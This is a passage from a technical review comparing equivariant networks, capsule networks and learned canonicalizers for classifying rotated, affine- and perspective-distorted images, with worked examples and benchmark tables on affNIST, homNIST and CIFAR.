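density(ξ) = det( 1 + ad/2! + ad²/3! + ad³/4! + ... )          ad(Y) = [ξ, Y]
```

The formula corrects for the way the exponential map distorts volume. If all the transformations commute, every bracket is zero and the density is 1 everywhere. The simplest group in which they don't commute consists of enlargements and shifts of a line. For an enlargement factor of eᵃ, its density is (eᵃ − 1)/a, which is 1.44 for a doubling and 0.72 for a halving, so the samples should include doublings twice as often as halvings.

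The Metropolis algorithm produces samples with these proportions. It starts at some ξ and repeatedly proposes a small random step. It takes the step if the density is higher at the new point. Otherwise it takes the step with a probability equal to the new density divided by the old one, so it would accept half of the proposed moves from a doubling to a halving. Because the algorithm uses only ratios, it doesn't need the total volume. MacDonald and colleagues ran many of these chains in parallel, which was about ten times as fast as drawing the samples one after another.

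In the rearranged convolution, transforming the input by v replaces M(gh⁻¹) with M(v⁻¹gh⁻¹), which gives the output at v⁻¹g for any values of h. The layer is therefore exactly equivariant for any fixed set of samples, even a single sample. The measured errors come from the lifting layer, which sums over pixels instead of integrating. Its relative squared error was 5.5% for the affine version and 6.9% for the projective one.

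Using only a few samples still hurts performance. The network draws new samples every time it processes an image, so an image and its transformed copy normally get different ones, and the exact result does not apply to them. With one sample per convolution, accuracy fell to 36% even on clean digits. MacDonald and colleagues attribute this drop to random variation that makes the network hard to train.

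The last layer should turn equivariance into invariance by taking the maximum response over the whole group, but a program cannot search an unbounded group. MacDonald and colleagues take the maximum over a bounded region around the identity. They prove that if the maximum lies strictly inside this region, any sufficiently small transformation of the image leaves the result unchanged.

This guarantee is much weaker than full invariance. Suppose the group consists of shifts along a line, the region runs from −3 to 3, and the responses have a peak of height 5 at 0 and another of height 8 at 3.5. The result is 5 because the higher peak lies outside the region. A shift to the left of slightly more than half a unit moves that peak into the region and changes the result to 8. The theorem does not specify how small a "sufficiently small" transformation must be, and the limit depends on the image.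 In practice the network also searches only a random sample of transformations, 100 in the largest test, and MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only for the idealised model.

The most serious problem with stacking these layers is that computation grows exponentially with depth. To compute one output, a layer needs the previous layer's response at gh⁻¹ for each of N samples. Each of those responses needs N more from the layer before, so L layers take N^L evaluations. With 100 samples, two layers take 10,000 evaluations and three take a million. Quarter-turn networks avoid this growth because composing two members of a finite group gives another member, whose response the network has already stored. Composing two randomly sampled transformations almost never gives another transformation in the sample.

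MacDonald and colleagues used a single layer of this kind after the lifting layer. They hope to use fewer samples in deeper networks, but three layers with 25 samples each would still take 15,625 evaluations. Without the nonlinear functions between layers, computation would grow in proportion to depth, but the network would be much less able to represent complicated patterns, since a chain of linear layers is itself linear.

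### Splitting a map into a stretch and a rotation

Mironenco and Forré replace the logarithm with coordinates that cover every invertible linear map except those that include a reflection. They use the polar decomposition, a standard result of linear algebra. It writes any such matrix A in exactly one way as A = P·R, where R is a rotation and P stretches the plane by positive factors along two perpendicular axes. One finds P as the square root of A times its transpose Aᵀ, and then R = P⁻¹A. For the map without a logarithm, the calculation is

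```
A   = |-1  0|      A·Aᵀ = |1  0|      P = |1  0|      R = P⁻¹·A = |-1  0|
      | 0 -2|             |0  4|          |0  2|                  | 0 -1|
```

The logarithm of P has 0 and ln 2 = 0.693 on its diagonal, and the logarithm of R is πJ. In general, P has a symmetric logarithm with three free entries, and R has one angle. These four numbers and two more for the shift are the six coordinates of an affine map. Every map has exactly one set of coordinates, but the angle jumps from 180° to −180° at a half-turn, so two almost identical maps can have quite different coordinates.

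The decomposition also splits the Haar measure into a measure on the stretches and one on the rotations, so one can draw a stretch and a rotation independently and multiply them. Mironenco and Forré space the rotation angles evenly around the circle and draw the stretches from a log-normal distribution centred on the identity, which favours mild stretches over strong ones.

That choice weakens their claim that the layers are equivariant "in expectation", meaning on average over the random samples. The claim requires samples from the Haar measure, which does not favour any stretch. A distribution centred on the identity gives less weight to responses far from it, and the layer's formula does not correct for this. The layers are still equivariant to rotation in expectation, because the angles are uniform, but they should be only roughly equivariant to stretching, and most closely for small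 stretches.

Global coordinates make deeper networks computationally feasible. Because the small network can compute a weight for any relative pose, the layer can keep the original form of the convolution, with M(h) · F(g⁻¹h). It then needs its input only at the same N sampled transformations h for every g. Computing N outputs from N inputs takes N² weights per layer, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to depth. With ten samples, ten layers need 1,000 weights for each filter, whereas the nested scheme of MacDonald and colleagues would need ten billion evaluations. Shifts take even less computation because the layer can handle them with an ordinary fast convolution.

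In exchange, the layer loses the exact equivariance that MacDonald and colleagues get for a fixed set of samples. Transforming the image by v moves the response at h to vh, which is almost never one of the sampled points. Mironenco and Forré found that accuracy dropped significantly with six samples or fewer and stopped improving beyond about 12 to 14. MacDonald and colleagues used 100, but the architectures also differ, so it is hard to attribute the lower sample count to the sampling alone.

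The theory behind this method also applies to the projective group. An invertible 3x3 matrix can be rescaled to have determinant 1, and the polar decomposition then splits it into a three-dimensional rotation with three parameters and a stretch with five. The rotation describes the effect of turning a camera on the spot. But Mironenco and Forré build only affine networks, and their tests on homNIST use these same networks, which are not designed to be equivariant to perspective.

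### Layers built from derivatives

Lifting multiplies the size of every layer, and sampling adds noise. Sangalli, Blusseau and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Invariants for SE(2)-Equivariant Networks*, avoid both for rotations and shifts. At each pixel, they combine derivatives of the brightness into quantities that do not depend on how the image is rotated. The layer outputs an ordinary image of these quantities, which rotates with the input.

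They find the quantities with the method of moving frames. At every pixel, one turns the coordinate axes until the x axis points along the gradient, the direction in which brightness increases fastest, and then measures the derivatives along the turned axes. If the image turns, the axes turn with it and the measurements stay the same. The second derivative along the gradient, for instance, is

```
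(u_xx·u_x² + 2·u_xy·u_x·u_y + u_yy·u_y²) / (u_x² + u_y²)
```

For the image u = xy, this equals 1 at the point (1, 1). Turning the image clockwise by 45° gives u = (x² − y²)/2 and moves the point to (√2, 0), where the value is again 1. (The table that Sangalli and colleagues print omits the 2 in the middle term, without which the values would be 0.5 and 1.)

Each block of their network blurs the image slightly, takes derivatives up to second or third order, computes the invariants and combines them at every pixel with learned weights. The gradient has no direction where the image is flat, so they multiply the invariants by the gradient's length to keep them well defined. A network of six such blocks has only 11,000 to 13,000 weights. After training on upright digits, it misclassified about 2.5% of rotated ones.

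More parameters require more derivatives. Fixing a point of the image uses up the two shifts, which leaves four parameters for an affine map. The first and second derivatives at the point are five numbers, so one combination of them should be affine-invariant. That combination is

```
(u_x²·u_yy − 2·u_x·u_y·u_xy + u_y²·u_xx) / (u_xx·u_yy − u_xy²)
```

An affine map divides both the numerator and the denominator by the square of its determinant, so the determinant cancels in the ratio. But on a perfectly straight edge both are zero and the ratio is undefined, which is a problem because edges carry much of the information in an image. An affine network with a fixed round blur is also only approximately equivariant, because the blur stays round when the image rotates but would need to become oval when the image is stretched. Li and colleagues used differential invariants for affine maps in a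 CVPR 2024 paper.

### Why perspective is harder

Once a point is fixed, a homography has six parameters left, but an image has only five first and second derivatives at that point. Including the third derivatives brings the number to nine, enough for projective invariants to exist, but these derivatives are very sensitive to noise. If each pixel has independent noise of size 1, the difference between two neighbours has noise of size 1.4, a second difference 2.4 and a third difference 4.5, while in smooth regions the differences get smaller as the order rises.

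Integrals over the whole image are less sensitive to noise. Researchers have long built affine invariants from them, because an affine map multiplies every area by the same factor, which a suitable ratio of integrals removes. *Fist Order Joint Differential Projective Invariants* (Bedratyuk, 2025) explains that this fails for homographies because their area factor changes from point to point, so it stays inside the integral and in general nothing cancels it. A full description of the projective invariants of images is still an open problem.

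His alternative combines several points and uses only the first derivatives at each. In *Joint Projective Invariants on First Jet Spaces of Point Configurations* (Bedratyuk, 2025), he derives a complete set of such invariants for three or more points, again with moving frames. One of these invariants uses only two of the points. It is the dot product of the first point's gradient with the displacement between the points, multiplied by the same dot product for the second point's gradient.

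For example, an image's brightness may rise by 2 units per pixel at x = 0 on the horizontal axis and by 3 units per pixel at x = 20. The perspective map used earlier moves the second point to x = 10 and squeezes its surroundings to a quarter of their width, so the brightness there rises four times as fast.

| | Distance | Gradient at first point | Gradient at second point | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
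| before | 20 | 2 | 3 | (2 · 20) · (3 · 20) = 2,400 |
| after | 10 | 2 | 12 | (2 · 10) · (12 · 10) = 2,400 |

First derivatives are enough, but the number of pixel combinations grows quickly. A 28 by 28 image has about 307,000 pairs and 80 million triples. Invariants also cannot recover the detail lost when a homography squeezes part of an image into very few pixels. Bedratyuk points out that this loss can make different digital images nearly indistinguishable.

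The term "projectively equivariant" has a second meaning. *In search of projectively equivariant networks* (Bökman, Kahl and Flinth, 2022) uses it for networks whose output transforms correctly up to multiplication by a number. Its example is a detector for the letter T whose score changes sign when the image is flipped upside down. The transformations may be ordinary flips or rotations, because "projective" here refers to ignoring the factor in the output, not to perspective in the image.

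## How well do equivariant networks and capsule networks hold up on transformed images?

On transformed digits, the best equivariant networks and the best capsule network reach about 98% accuracy without training on affine or projective copies. The ordinary convolutional networks described earlier scored 55% to 66% on affNIST. There is less evidence from photographs, and most of it concerns rotation.

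### Scores on affNIST and homNIST

Capsule networks use small groups of neurons to represent whether a part is present and how it is positioned. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) introduced a version that made affNIST a standard test. The most accurate capsule network in the table comes from *Capsule Routing via Variational Bayes* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Leontidis and Kollias, 2019). The two plain convolutional networks come from *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021). affConv and homConv are the affine and projective networks of MacDonald and colleagues.

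| Network | affNIST | homNIST | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain, fully connected last layers | 66.1 | – | 35.4M |
| plain, global average pooling | 94.1 | – | 5.3M |
| rotation-equivariant | 57.1 | 82.5 | 7.07M |
| affConv | 95.1 | – | 373K |
| homConv | – | 95.7 | 376K |
| Mironenco and Forré, area-preserving maps | 98.5 | 98.3 | 370K |
| Mironenco and Forré, affine maps without reflection | 97.4 | 97.7 | 395K |
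| capsules, 2017 | 79 | 75.0 | 13.5M |
| capsules, group-equivariant | 89.1 | 84.7 | 235K |
| capsules, one shared matrix and no routing | 93.2 | – | 7.5M |
| capsules, routing uncertainty | 97.7 | – | over 580K |
| capsules, variational Bayes | 98.1 | – | 175K |

Rotation equivariance alone does not help on affNIST or homNIST. On affNIST, the rotation-equivariant network scored about the same as the ordinary ResNet18 that Kim and colleagues tested (55.5%), and on homNIST it scored lower (82.5% against 88.0%). Its symmetry covers little of the variation in affNIST, which, according to Gu and colleagues, rotates digits by at most 20° but also shears them, scales each axis by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, and shifts them by up to 8 pixels. Karella, Allen and colleagues (2026) report in *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal* that a network of the same family reached 97.2% when the test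 digits were only rotated.

A network built for a larger symmetry group can be less accurate. Mironenco and Forré's area-preserving network beats their network for the larger group by 1.1 points on affNIST and 0.6 on homNIST. They attribute this to the small amount of scaling in affNIST. That is plausible, since a digit stretched by 1.2 in one direction and shrunk to 0.8 in the other keeps 96% of its area. If they are right, the network for the larger group should be more accurate on a test set with strong scaling, but they did not test this.

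Both of Mironenco and Forré's networks also beat homConv on homNIST, although only homConv is built for perspective. A mild homography is close to an affine map within any small region, which may be why affine equivariance is enough here. The architectures also differ, so the result doesn't show that projective equivariance is useless. Testing that would require comparing the same network with affine and with projective layers. The 95.71% that Mironenco and Forré's table lists for affConv on homNIST is homConv's score in the original table, so it can't serve as the affine half of this comparison.

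MacDonald and colleagues report that the two capsule networks they could test score at least four points lower on homNIST than on affNIST. However, the affNIST scores come from the original papers, while MacDonald and colleagues ran the homNIST tests themselves, so differences in training may account for part of the drop.

### What the guarantee is worth in practice

A continuous group convolution averages over random transformations, and MacDonald and colleagues retrained their networks with fewer of them.

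| Samples per convolution | affConv, clean | affConv, affNIST | homConv, clean | homConv, homNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.3 | 94.1 | 98.9 | 95.7 |
| 50 | 98.1 | 92.5 | 98.4 | 94.7 |
| 25 | 96.3 | 88.0 | 97.2 | 92.2 |
| 1 | 36.0 | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.3 |

Each row comes from a single training run per network, so differences of less than a point mean little. Cutting the number of samples from 100 to 25 lowered affConv's accuracy by 2 points on clean digits and 6 on affNIST. The larger drop on affNIST suggests that coarse sampling makes the network less invariant as well as harder to train, though noise may just reduce accuracy more on harder images. The number of transformations in the final maximum matters less. Cutting it from 100 to 25 lowered affNIST accuracy from 94.6% to 91.5%, though with only one transformation accuracy fell to 51.1%.

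The first layer's equivariance errors, 5.5% for affConv and 6.9% for homConv, are squared, and their square roots are 23% and 26%. So after a transformation, the first layer's responses typically differ from the exactly equivariant ones by about a quarter of their size, and the later layers pass this error on even if they are exactly equivariant. The main evidence that these networks are robust is therefore their measured accuracy, but this is an average over random transformations, so we can infer little from it about the worst case.

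Mironenco and Forré measured equivariance error only on untrained networks with random weights, and they acknowledge that they have no bound on it. They also plot test error on affNIST and homNIST against the number of samples. If they used those curves to choose ten samples, their scores slightly overstate performance.

### Routing by agreement

A capsule outputs a vector. The vector's length, always below 1, represents the probability that a part or object is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, orientation and stroke thickness. When the part rotates, only the direction should change.

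Each capsule i in one layer predicts the output of every capsule j in the next by multiplying its own output uᵢ by a learned matrix Wᵢⱼ. Sabour and colleagues call the procedure that combines these predictions, or votes, routing by agreement. It repeats the last three lines below, usually three times:

```
vote       ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ · uᵢ
weight     cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ)                   bᵢⱼ starts at 0
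output     sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ · ûᵢⱼ     vⱼ = sⱼ · ‖sⱼ‖ / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²)
update     bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ
```

The formula for vⱼ, known as squashing, keeps the direction of sⱼ and brings its length below 1. The update raises the weight of a vote that points in the same direction as the combined output.

Suppose two capsules that detect strokes vote on whether the image shows a 7 or a 4. Both vote (1, 0) for the 7. For the 4, one votes (1, 0) and the other (−1, 0).

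| Round | Weight on the 7 | Length of the 7 capsule | Length of the 4 capsule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0 |

The matching votes reinforce each other and the conflicting ones cancel. If rotating the image turned both votes for the 7 to (0, 1), the final length would still be 0.69. But the votes aren't guaranteed to turn together, because the matrices are free parameters and the lowest capsules take their values from ordinary convolutions.

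Later designs come closer to equivariance. In the network of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, each capsule i has a 4x4 pose matrix Mᵢ and casts a vote Mᵢ·Wᵢⱼ for capsule j. If a change of viewpoint multiplies every Mᵢ on the left by the same matrix T, every vote becomes T·Mᵢ·Wᵢⱼ, so votes that matched before still match. The network then finds tight clusters of votes. It estimates a probability distribution for each cluster's position and spread, which prevents a cluster from shrinking to a single vote with no spread. The first layer still has to learn poses that change by T when the viewpoint does.

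### Is it the routing that helps?

In the original experiment, Sabour and colleagues stopped training a capsule network and a conventional network when each reached about 99.2% accuracy on clean digits, to make the comparison fair. On affNIST, the capsule network scored 79% and the conventional network 66%.

Gu and colleagues showed that the conventional network was a weak baseline because it ended in fully connected layers, which do not preserve the convolutional layers' equivariance to shifts. They took the capsule network's two convolutional layers, added global average pooling and one output layer, and reached 94.1% accuracy without capsules.

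They also took a simplified capsule network, with no routing and one matrix shared by all the lower capsules, and changed one component at a time.

| Change | MNIST | affNIST |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.3 | 93.6 |
| add routing | 99.2 | 90.1 |
| give each lower capsule its own matrices | 99.0 | 80.5 |
| remove squashing | 97.9 | 80.4 |
| use the ordinary classification loss | 99.3 | 94.7 |

Sharing the matrix has a large effect because it makes the capsule layer essentially global average pooling. The squashing result is harder to interpret because that network was also less accurate on clean digits. The gain from the ordinary loss is no larger than the variation between training runs.

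The original comparison also gave the capsule network larger filters (9x9) than the conventional network (5x5). With 5x5 filters, the capsule network's affNIST accuracy falls to 70.3%, only four points above the conventional network's. Gu and colleagues attribute the original gap to filter size, but filter size alone can't explain it, because enlarging the conventional network's filters from 5x5 to 7x7 raised its score by less than a point.

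The paper's title is broader than its experiments justify, and its conclusion covers only capsule networks with the 2017 routing algorithm. The paper cites the variational Bayes network but leaves it out of the comparison. That network scores four points higher than the paper's plain network, with about one thirtieth of the parameters.

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) give further evidence against the 2017 algorithm in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*. They trained 81 capsule architectures on randomly placed MNIST digits and tested them on affNIST. The best reached 88% accuracy, and the same architecture with fixed, equal weights reached 92%. Equal weights gave higher accuracy for all 21 architectures they list. They also found that capsule lengths changed when the image was transformed, and changed more under larger transformations, which contradicts the idea behind capsules.

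On CIFAR-10, routing by agreement did at least as well as equal weights for all 21 architectures that Mitterreiter and colleagues list, although they say that equal weights did better there too. Without routing, the accuracy of some of the deeper architectures fell to 21% or less. The case against routing by agreement is strong for affNIST but doesn't extend to photographs.

Newer capsule networks have not clearly improved on the variational Bayes result. *Capsule network with shortcut routing* (2023) reports affNIST scores between 79% and 92%, depending on network size and routing method.

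### Why networks without a guarantee score as high

An exact equivariance guarantee covers every transformation in a group, but affNIST tests only a small part of the affine group. A network that tolerates 20° of rotation and 20% scaling can therefore score as high as one that tolerates any amount. Natural variation in handwriting also exposes the network to some slanted and tilted digits during training.

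The training conditions also differ. Sabour and colleagues and Gu and colleagues placed the training digits at random positions on the 40x40 canvas, which amounts to augmentation with shifts. Mironenco and Forré only padded the digits and used no augmentation. This difference may partly explain why ResNet18 scored 55.5% on affNIST after Kim and colleagues trained it on padded digits, nearly 39 points less than the plain network of Gu and colleagues. Both are ordinary networks that end in global average pooling.

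Depth may also matter. The plain network of Gu and colleagues has only two convolutional layers before pooling, so each feature depends on a 17x17-pixel patch. Averaging these features over the image discards the exact arrangement of the patches, and a moderate shear or stretch changes each patch less than it changes the whole digit. No experiment has separated the effect of depth from that of the random placement.

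An invariant network can still give every transformed version of an image the same wrong label. The group-equivariant capsule network has more theory behind it than the variational Bayes network but scores nine points lower. The two best networks in the table differ by 0.4 points, which is too little to favour either approach given how differently they were built. A third approach, from Shumaylov and colleagues, needs no special architecture. It combines an ordinary pretrained classifier with a test-time search, and they report higher accuracy than MacDonald and colleagues on both test sets.

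### Photographs and larger networks

Equivariance can beat augmentation on small photographs when the test transformations belong exactly to the network's group. *GC-LIF* (2026) tests networks on quarter turns of each image in five datasets. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on upright images lost 19 to 59 points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a group-equivariant network trained only on upright images did better than an ordinary one trained on rotated images. The same was true for pictures of clothing and Japanese characters, but the differences on MNIST and CIFAR-100 were less certain.

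Yang and colleagues found the reverse on CIFAR-10, but they tested rotations of up to 30° on a network whose equivariance was guaranteed only for quarter turns. The networks in *GC-LIF* are also fairly weak. With augmentation, the ordinary one reached only 73.5% on CIFAR-10 over all quarter turns and reflections, so equivariance might help a stronger network less.

Karella and colleagues tested continuous rotation on larger images. At every pixel, their layer measures how the surroundings vary around a circle. For each frequency k, this gives a strength and a phase θₖ. Rotating the image by α adds kα to θₖ and α to θ₁, so the difference θₖ − k·θ₁ stays the same. The layer passes on the strengths and the cosines of these differences, and the rest of the network can be standard.

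The claim that these features preserve all information except the pose is too strong. Mirroring an image only reverses the sign of each difference, which leaves the cosine unchanged, so the network can't distinguish an image from its mirror image. This hardly matters for satellite pictures, but it would make a "b" and a "d" indistinguishable in many typefaces.

The table compares their network with a steerable rotation-equivariant one.

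| Images | Karella and colleagues | Steerable network | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| satellite scenes (RESISC45) | 85.8 | 84.0 | 230K vs 365K |
| satellite land use (EuroSAT) | 95.3 | 93.9 | 149K vs 363K |
| electron microscopy | 87.0 | 87.3 | 248K vs 363K |
| galaxies | 83.3 | 84.4 | 227K vs 363K |
| tissue sections | 92.3 | 91.6 | 228K vs 363K |

The new network is competitive and faster to train. On the microscopy images, one pass through the training data took 98 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 227 for the steerable network. The new network's class scores also changed less under rotation on every dataset. But these images have no standard orientation in training or testing, so the accuracies measure whether symmetry helps with ordinary recognition. They don't test whether a network trained on upright photographs can handle rotated ones.

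The benefit is largest when data are scarce. On the microscopy images, a version with about 300,000 parameters beat a ResNet18 with 11 million trained on rotated and flipped copies, but its lead narrowed as the training set grew. Karella and colleagues acknowledge that augmentation and larger models can often achieve similar robustness when data are plentiful.

Capsule networks have scaled badly. Mitterreiter and colleagues calculate that the original design would need 44 billion parameters in its routing layer alone for ImageNet. Smaller first layers avoid this, but capsules in deeper networks can become permanently inactive. The gradient that updates a capsule's matrices is proportional to the capsule's output, and the gradient that reaches the capsule is proportional to the matrices, so once both are near zero, neither can recover. In a network with five capsule layers, this happened to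 63% of the capsules in the fourth layer. The best ImageNet accuracy Mitterreiter and colleagues found for any capsule network was 60.07%, compared with 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Researchers have tested rotation-equivariant networks on ImageNet, including Dumont and colleagues in their work on geometric attacks. There seems to be no published ImageNet result for a network equivariant to the affine or projective group. MacDonald and colleagues tested such networks only on digits, as did Mironenco and Forré, who call their experiments preliminary.

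Memory is one obstacle to using equivariant networks on larger images. With 42 channels and ten sampled transformations, a layer of Mironenco and Forré's network holds 420 numbers for every pixel. That is 672,000 numbers for a 40x40 digit and 21 million for a 224x224 photograph, about 26 times as many as the first layer of a ResNet-50 produces. Shrinking the feature maps early would reduce memory use but bring back the aliasing that makes ordinary networks sensitive to small shifts.

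## Can a trained module learn to straighten the image before classification?

A trained module can learn to straighten images, at least those that have been rotated, scaled or mildly sheared. With a good module in front of it, an ordinary classifier can be almost as accurate on transformed images as on the originals. This approach also avoids much of the memory use of affine-equivariant networks, because only the module has to handle the transformation. The accuracy gain over data augmentation is smaller, at under four percentage points in the comparisons below, and sometimes there is none.

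### The spatial transformer

Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, introduced the best-known module of this kind. It processes an image in three steps:

1. A small localisation network reads the image and outputs the parameters of a transformation, such as an affine map or a homography.
2. A grid generator applies this transformation to the position of every output pixel, which gives the place in the input where its colour should come from.
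3. A sampler looks up those places, using bilinear interpolation between pixels.

The last two steps are the same backward lookup that standard image software uses. The localisation network learns from the class labels alone, without examples of correct transformations, because the classification error can be backpropagated through the sampler.

To see how, take a lookup at x = 6.67 in a row of pixels where pixel 6 has brightness 0.2 and pixel 7 has 0.8. Between the two pixels, the output V and its slope are

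```
V     = 0.2·(7 − x) + 0.8·(x − 6)  =  0.6
dV/dx = 0.8 − 0.2                  =  0.6
```

If the image gets brighter to the right of the lookup point and a brighter output pixel would reduce the loss, the lookup should move right. Its horizontal position is x = a·x′ + b·y′ + s, where (x′, y′) is the output pixel, so the chain rule converts this movement into changes in a, b and s. Summing these changes over all output pixels gives the training signal for the localisation network. The brightness slope depends only on neighbouring pixels, so it can guide small corrections to the pose but may not lead to a distant one.

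On distorted MNIST digits, the affine module reduced a convolutional network's error from 1.2% to 0.7% under rotation and from 1.5% to 0.8% under projective distortion. A projective module did no better than the affine one on the projective digits, much as affine layers were enough on homNIST. Jaderberg and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of distortion, so these scores don't measure accuracy on unfamiliar poses. On photographs of house numbers, the module reduced the share of misread numbers from 4.0% to 3.6% in tight crops and from 5.6% to 3.9% in loose ones, where it could zoom in on the digits.

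### Why the prediction can be inconsistent

Let h(x) be the transformation that the module predicts for image x. The classifier then receives h(x)⁻¹·x. This straightened image is the same for every version of x if the prediction is equivariant, meaning that h(g·x) = g·h(x):

```
h(g·x)⁻¹·(g·x) = h(x)⁻¹·g⁻¹·g·x = h(x)⁻¹·x
```

A spatial transformer does not enforce this condition. Suppose the localisation network predicts a rotation of 5° for an image of a 7, and 25° for the same image turned by a further 30°. The consistent prediction would be 35°, so the second straightened image is tilted by 10° relative to the first.

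In *Equivariant Transformer Networks*, Tai, Bailis and Valiant (2019) tested how consistently networks predict the rotation of randomly rotated digits. An ordinary convolutional network was inconsistent after training on 10,000 examples. With 50,000, it was roughly consistent, but only over a limited range of angles. A rotation-equivariant network was approximately consistent after 10,000 examples. Its predictions were all off by about the same angle, which is harmless if the classifier learns together with the module, because the classifier still receives every digit in a consistent pose.

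### Turning rotation and scaling into shifts

An ordinary convolution can predict rotations consistently if the image is first redrawn in suitable coordinates, such as log-polar coordinates, where one axis is the angle around the centre and the other is the logarithm of the distance from it. The table shows how two points move when the image makes a quarter turn and doubles in size.

| Point | New position | Angle | Logarithm of distance |
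|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (0, 20) | 0° → 90° | 2.30 → 3.00 |
| (3, 4) | (−8, 6) | 53° → 143° | 1.61 → 2.30 |

Both points move by 90° along one axis and by ln 2, about 0.69, along the other. The whole redrawn image therefore shifts, and a convolutional network can track the shift, apart from the aliasing and border effects described earlier. This works only if the rotation and scaling are about the centre of the coordinate system, so some methods first predict that centre.

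Other transformations need other coordinates. The perspective map from the first section sends x to x / (0.05x + 1) and divides y by the same number. This adds 0.05 to 1/x and leaves y/x unchanged, so the map is a shift in the coordinates 1/x and y/x, which are undefined at x = 0.

No single coordinate system can turn the whole affine group into shifts. An image has two axes, so it allows only two independent shifts, while the affine group has six parameters. Shifts also commute, so even a two-parameter group can't be turned into shifts if its transformations don't commute, as with enlargement and sideways movement. Tai and colleagues cite the general result that suitable coordinates exist for any one-parameter group, and for commuting transformations with no more parameters than the image has dimensions.

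A chain of modules, called equivariant transformers, handles larger groups of transformations. Each module redraws the image in its own coordinates, predicts one parameter and undoes that part of the transformation. To avoid repeated blurring, the program combines the corrections and resamples the original image each time. The chain has no overall guarantee, because each module's input still contains the distortions left for later modules, and the module's coordinates don't turn those into shifts.

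They tested the chain on 10,000 MNIST digits under random rotation, shear, scaling and perspective. The table gives error rates after training on one or eight transformed versions of each digit. The squeeze stretches one axis and shrinks the other by the same factor.

| Network | One version | Eight versions |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary convolutional | 11.9 | 6.9 |
| log-polar input | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| with spatial transformers for shear and squeeze | 4.9 | 3.0 |
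| with equivariant transformers for shear and squeeze | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| with equivariant transformers for perspective as well | 3.8 | 2.6 |

The log-polar input alone accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The perspective modules help a little when each digit appears in one version and hardly at all when it appears in eight. There is no result for the full chain of ordinary spatial transformers because its training was unstable.

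The house-number test used single digits from street photographs with no added distortion. It gives these error rates:

| Network | Module | 10,000 examples | 68,000 examples | 600,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10 | none | 9.8 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-10 | spatial transformer | 9.8 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-10 | equivariant transformer | 8.2 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-34 | none | 8.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
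| ResNet-34 | equivariant transformer | 7.7 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

With 10,000 examples, the ResNet-10 with equivariant transformers beats a plain ResNet-34 that has more than four times as many parameters. With 600,000 examples, adding equivariant transformers improves the ResNet-34 by only 0.06 points. So consistent pose prediction mainly reduces the amount of training data needed here, as equivariant layers did on microscopy images.

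### Canonicalizers for pretrained models

Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*, generalised the idea to other groups. If h is equivariant, the combined system is invariant whatever classifier follows it. They describe two ways to build such a canonicalizer:

- An equivariant network outputs the transformation directly. For quarter turns, this can be a group-convolutional network with one score per orientation.
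- An ordinary network gives every transformed version of the image an energy, and the program picks the version with the lowest. An image and its rotated copy have the same set of versions, so they lead to the same choice unless there is a tie. Later methods use this kind of search without training a canonicalizer at all.

A consistent pose need not be one that the classifier can handle. A canonicalizer that turned every photograph upside down would be perfectly consistent and would ruin the accuracy of a pretrained network. Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*, solve this with an extra loss, the canonicalization prior. For every training image x, it adds

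```
−log P(no rotation | x)
```

where P is the canonicalizer's probability for each rotation. This loss works only if the canonicalizer is equivariant. An unconstrained network could minimise it by predicting "no rotation" for every image, including rotated ones. An equivariant network that predicts no rotation for an upright picture must predict a quarter turn for the same picture turned by 90°.

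They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with and without a canonicalizer and tested it on images rotated to all eight multiples of 45°.

| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, rotated | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 97.0 | 57.8 | 85.8 | 44.9 |
| augmentation with the same eight rotations | 95.8 | 94.4 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| canonicalizer without the prior | 93.3 | 93.0 | 78.5 | 77.5 |
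| canonicalizer with the prior | 96.2 | 95.3 | 83.4 | 82.1 |

The canonicalizer is consistent without the prior but scores below augmentation on both datasets. With the prior, it beats augmentation on rotated images by 0.1 to 3.5 points across two pretrained networks and three datasets.

The same method works without retraining the main model. Segment Anything, a model with 641 million parameters that outlines objects, scored a mean average precision of 62.3 out of 100 on upright photographs and 58.8 on average over quarter turns. A canonicalizer with 1.9 million parameters brought both scores to 62.1. For the older Mask R-CNN, the same treatment raised the rotated score from 27.7 to 44.5, close to the upright score of 45.6. A canonicalizer with only 0.2 million parameters reached 35.8 on both upright and rotated photographs, because it often failed to identify photographs that were already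 upright. Kaba and colleagues had argued that a canonicalizer can be simple because the classifier does the harder part of the task, but that seems too optimistic for complicated photographs.

van der Linden, Timans and Bekkers (2025), in *CP²*, confirm that a canonicalizer closes the gap for Mask R-CNN, with a score of 43.5 both upright and rotated. They report a much lower rotated score without it, 12.8 instead of 27.7, so the two evaluations probably differ in some detail. They also point out that one must choose the group of transformations in advance, though allowing for more rotations than actually occur did little harm in their tests.

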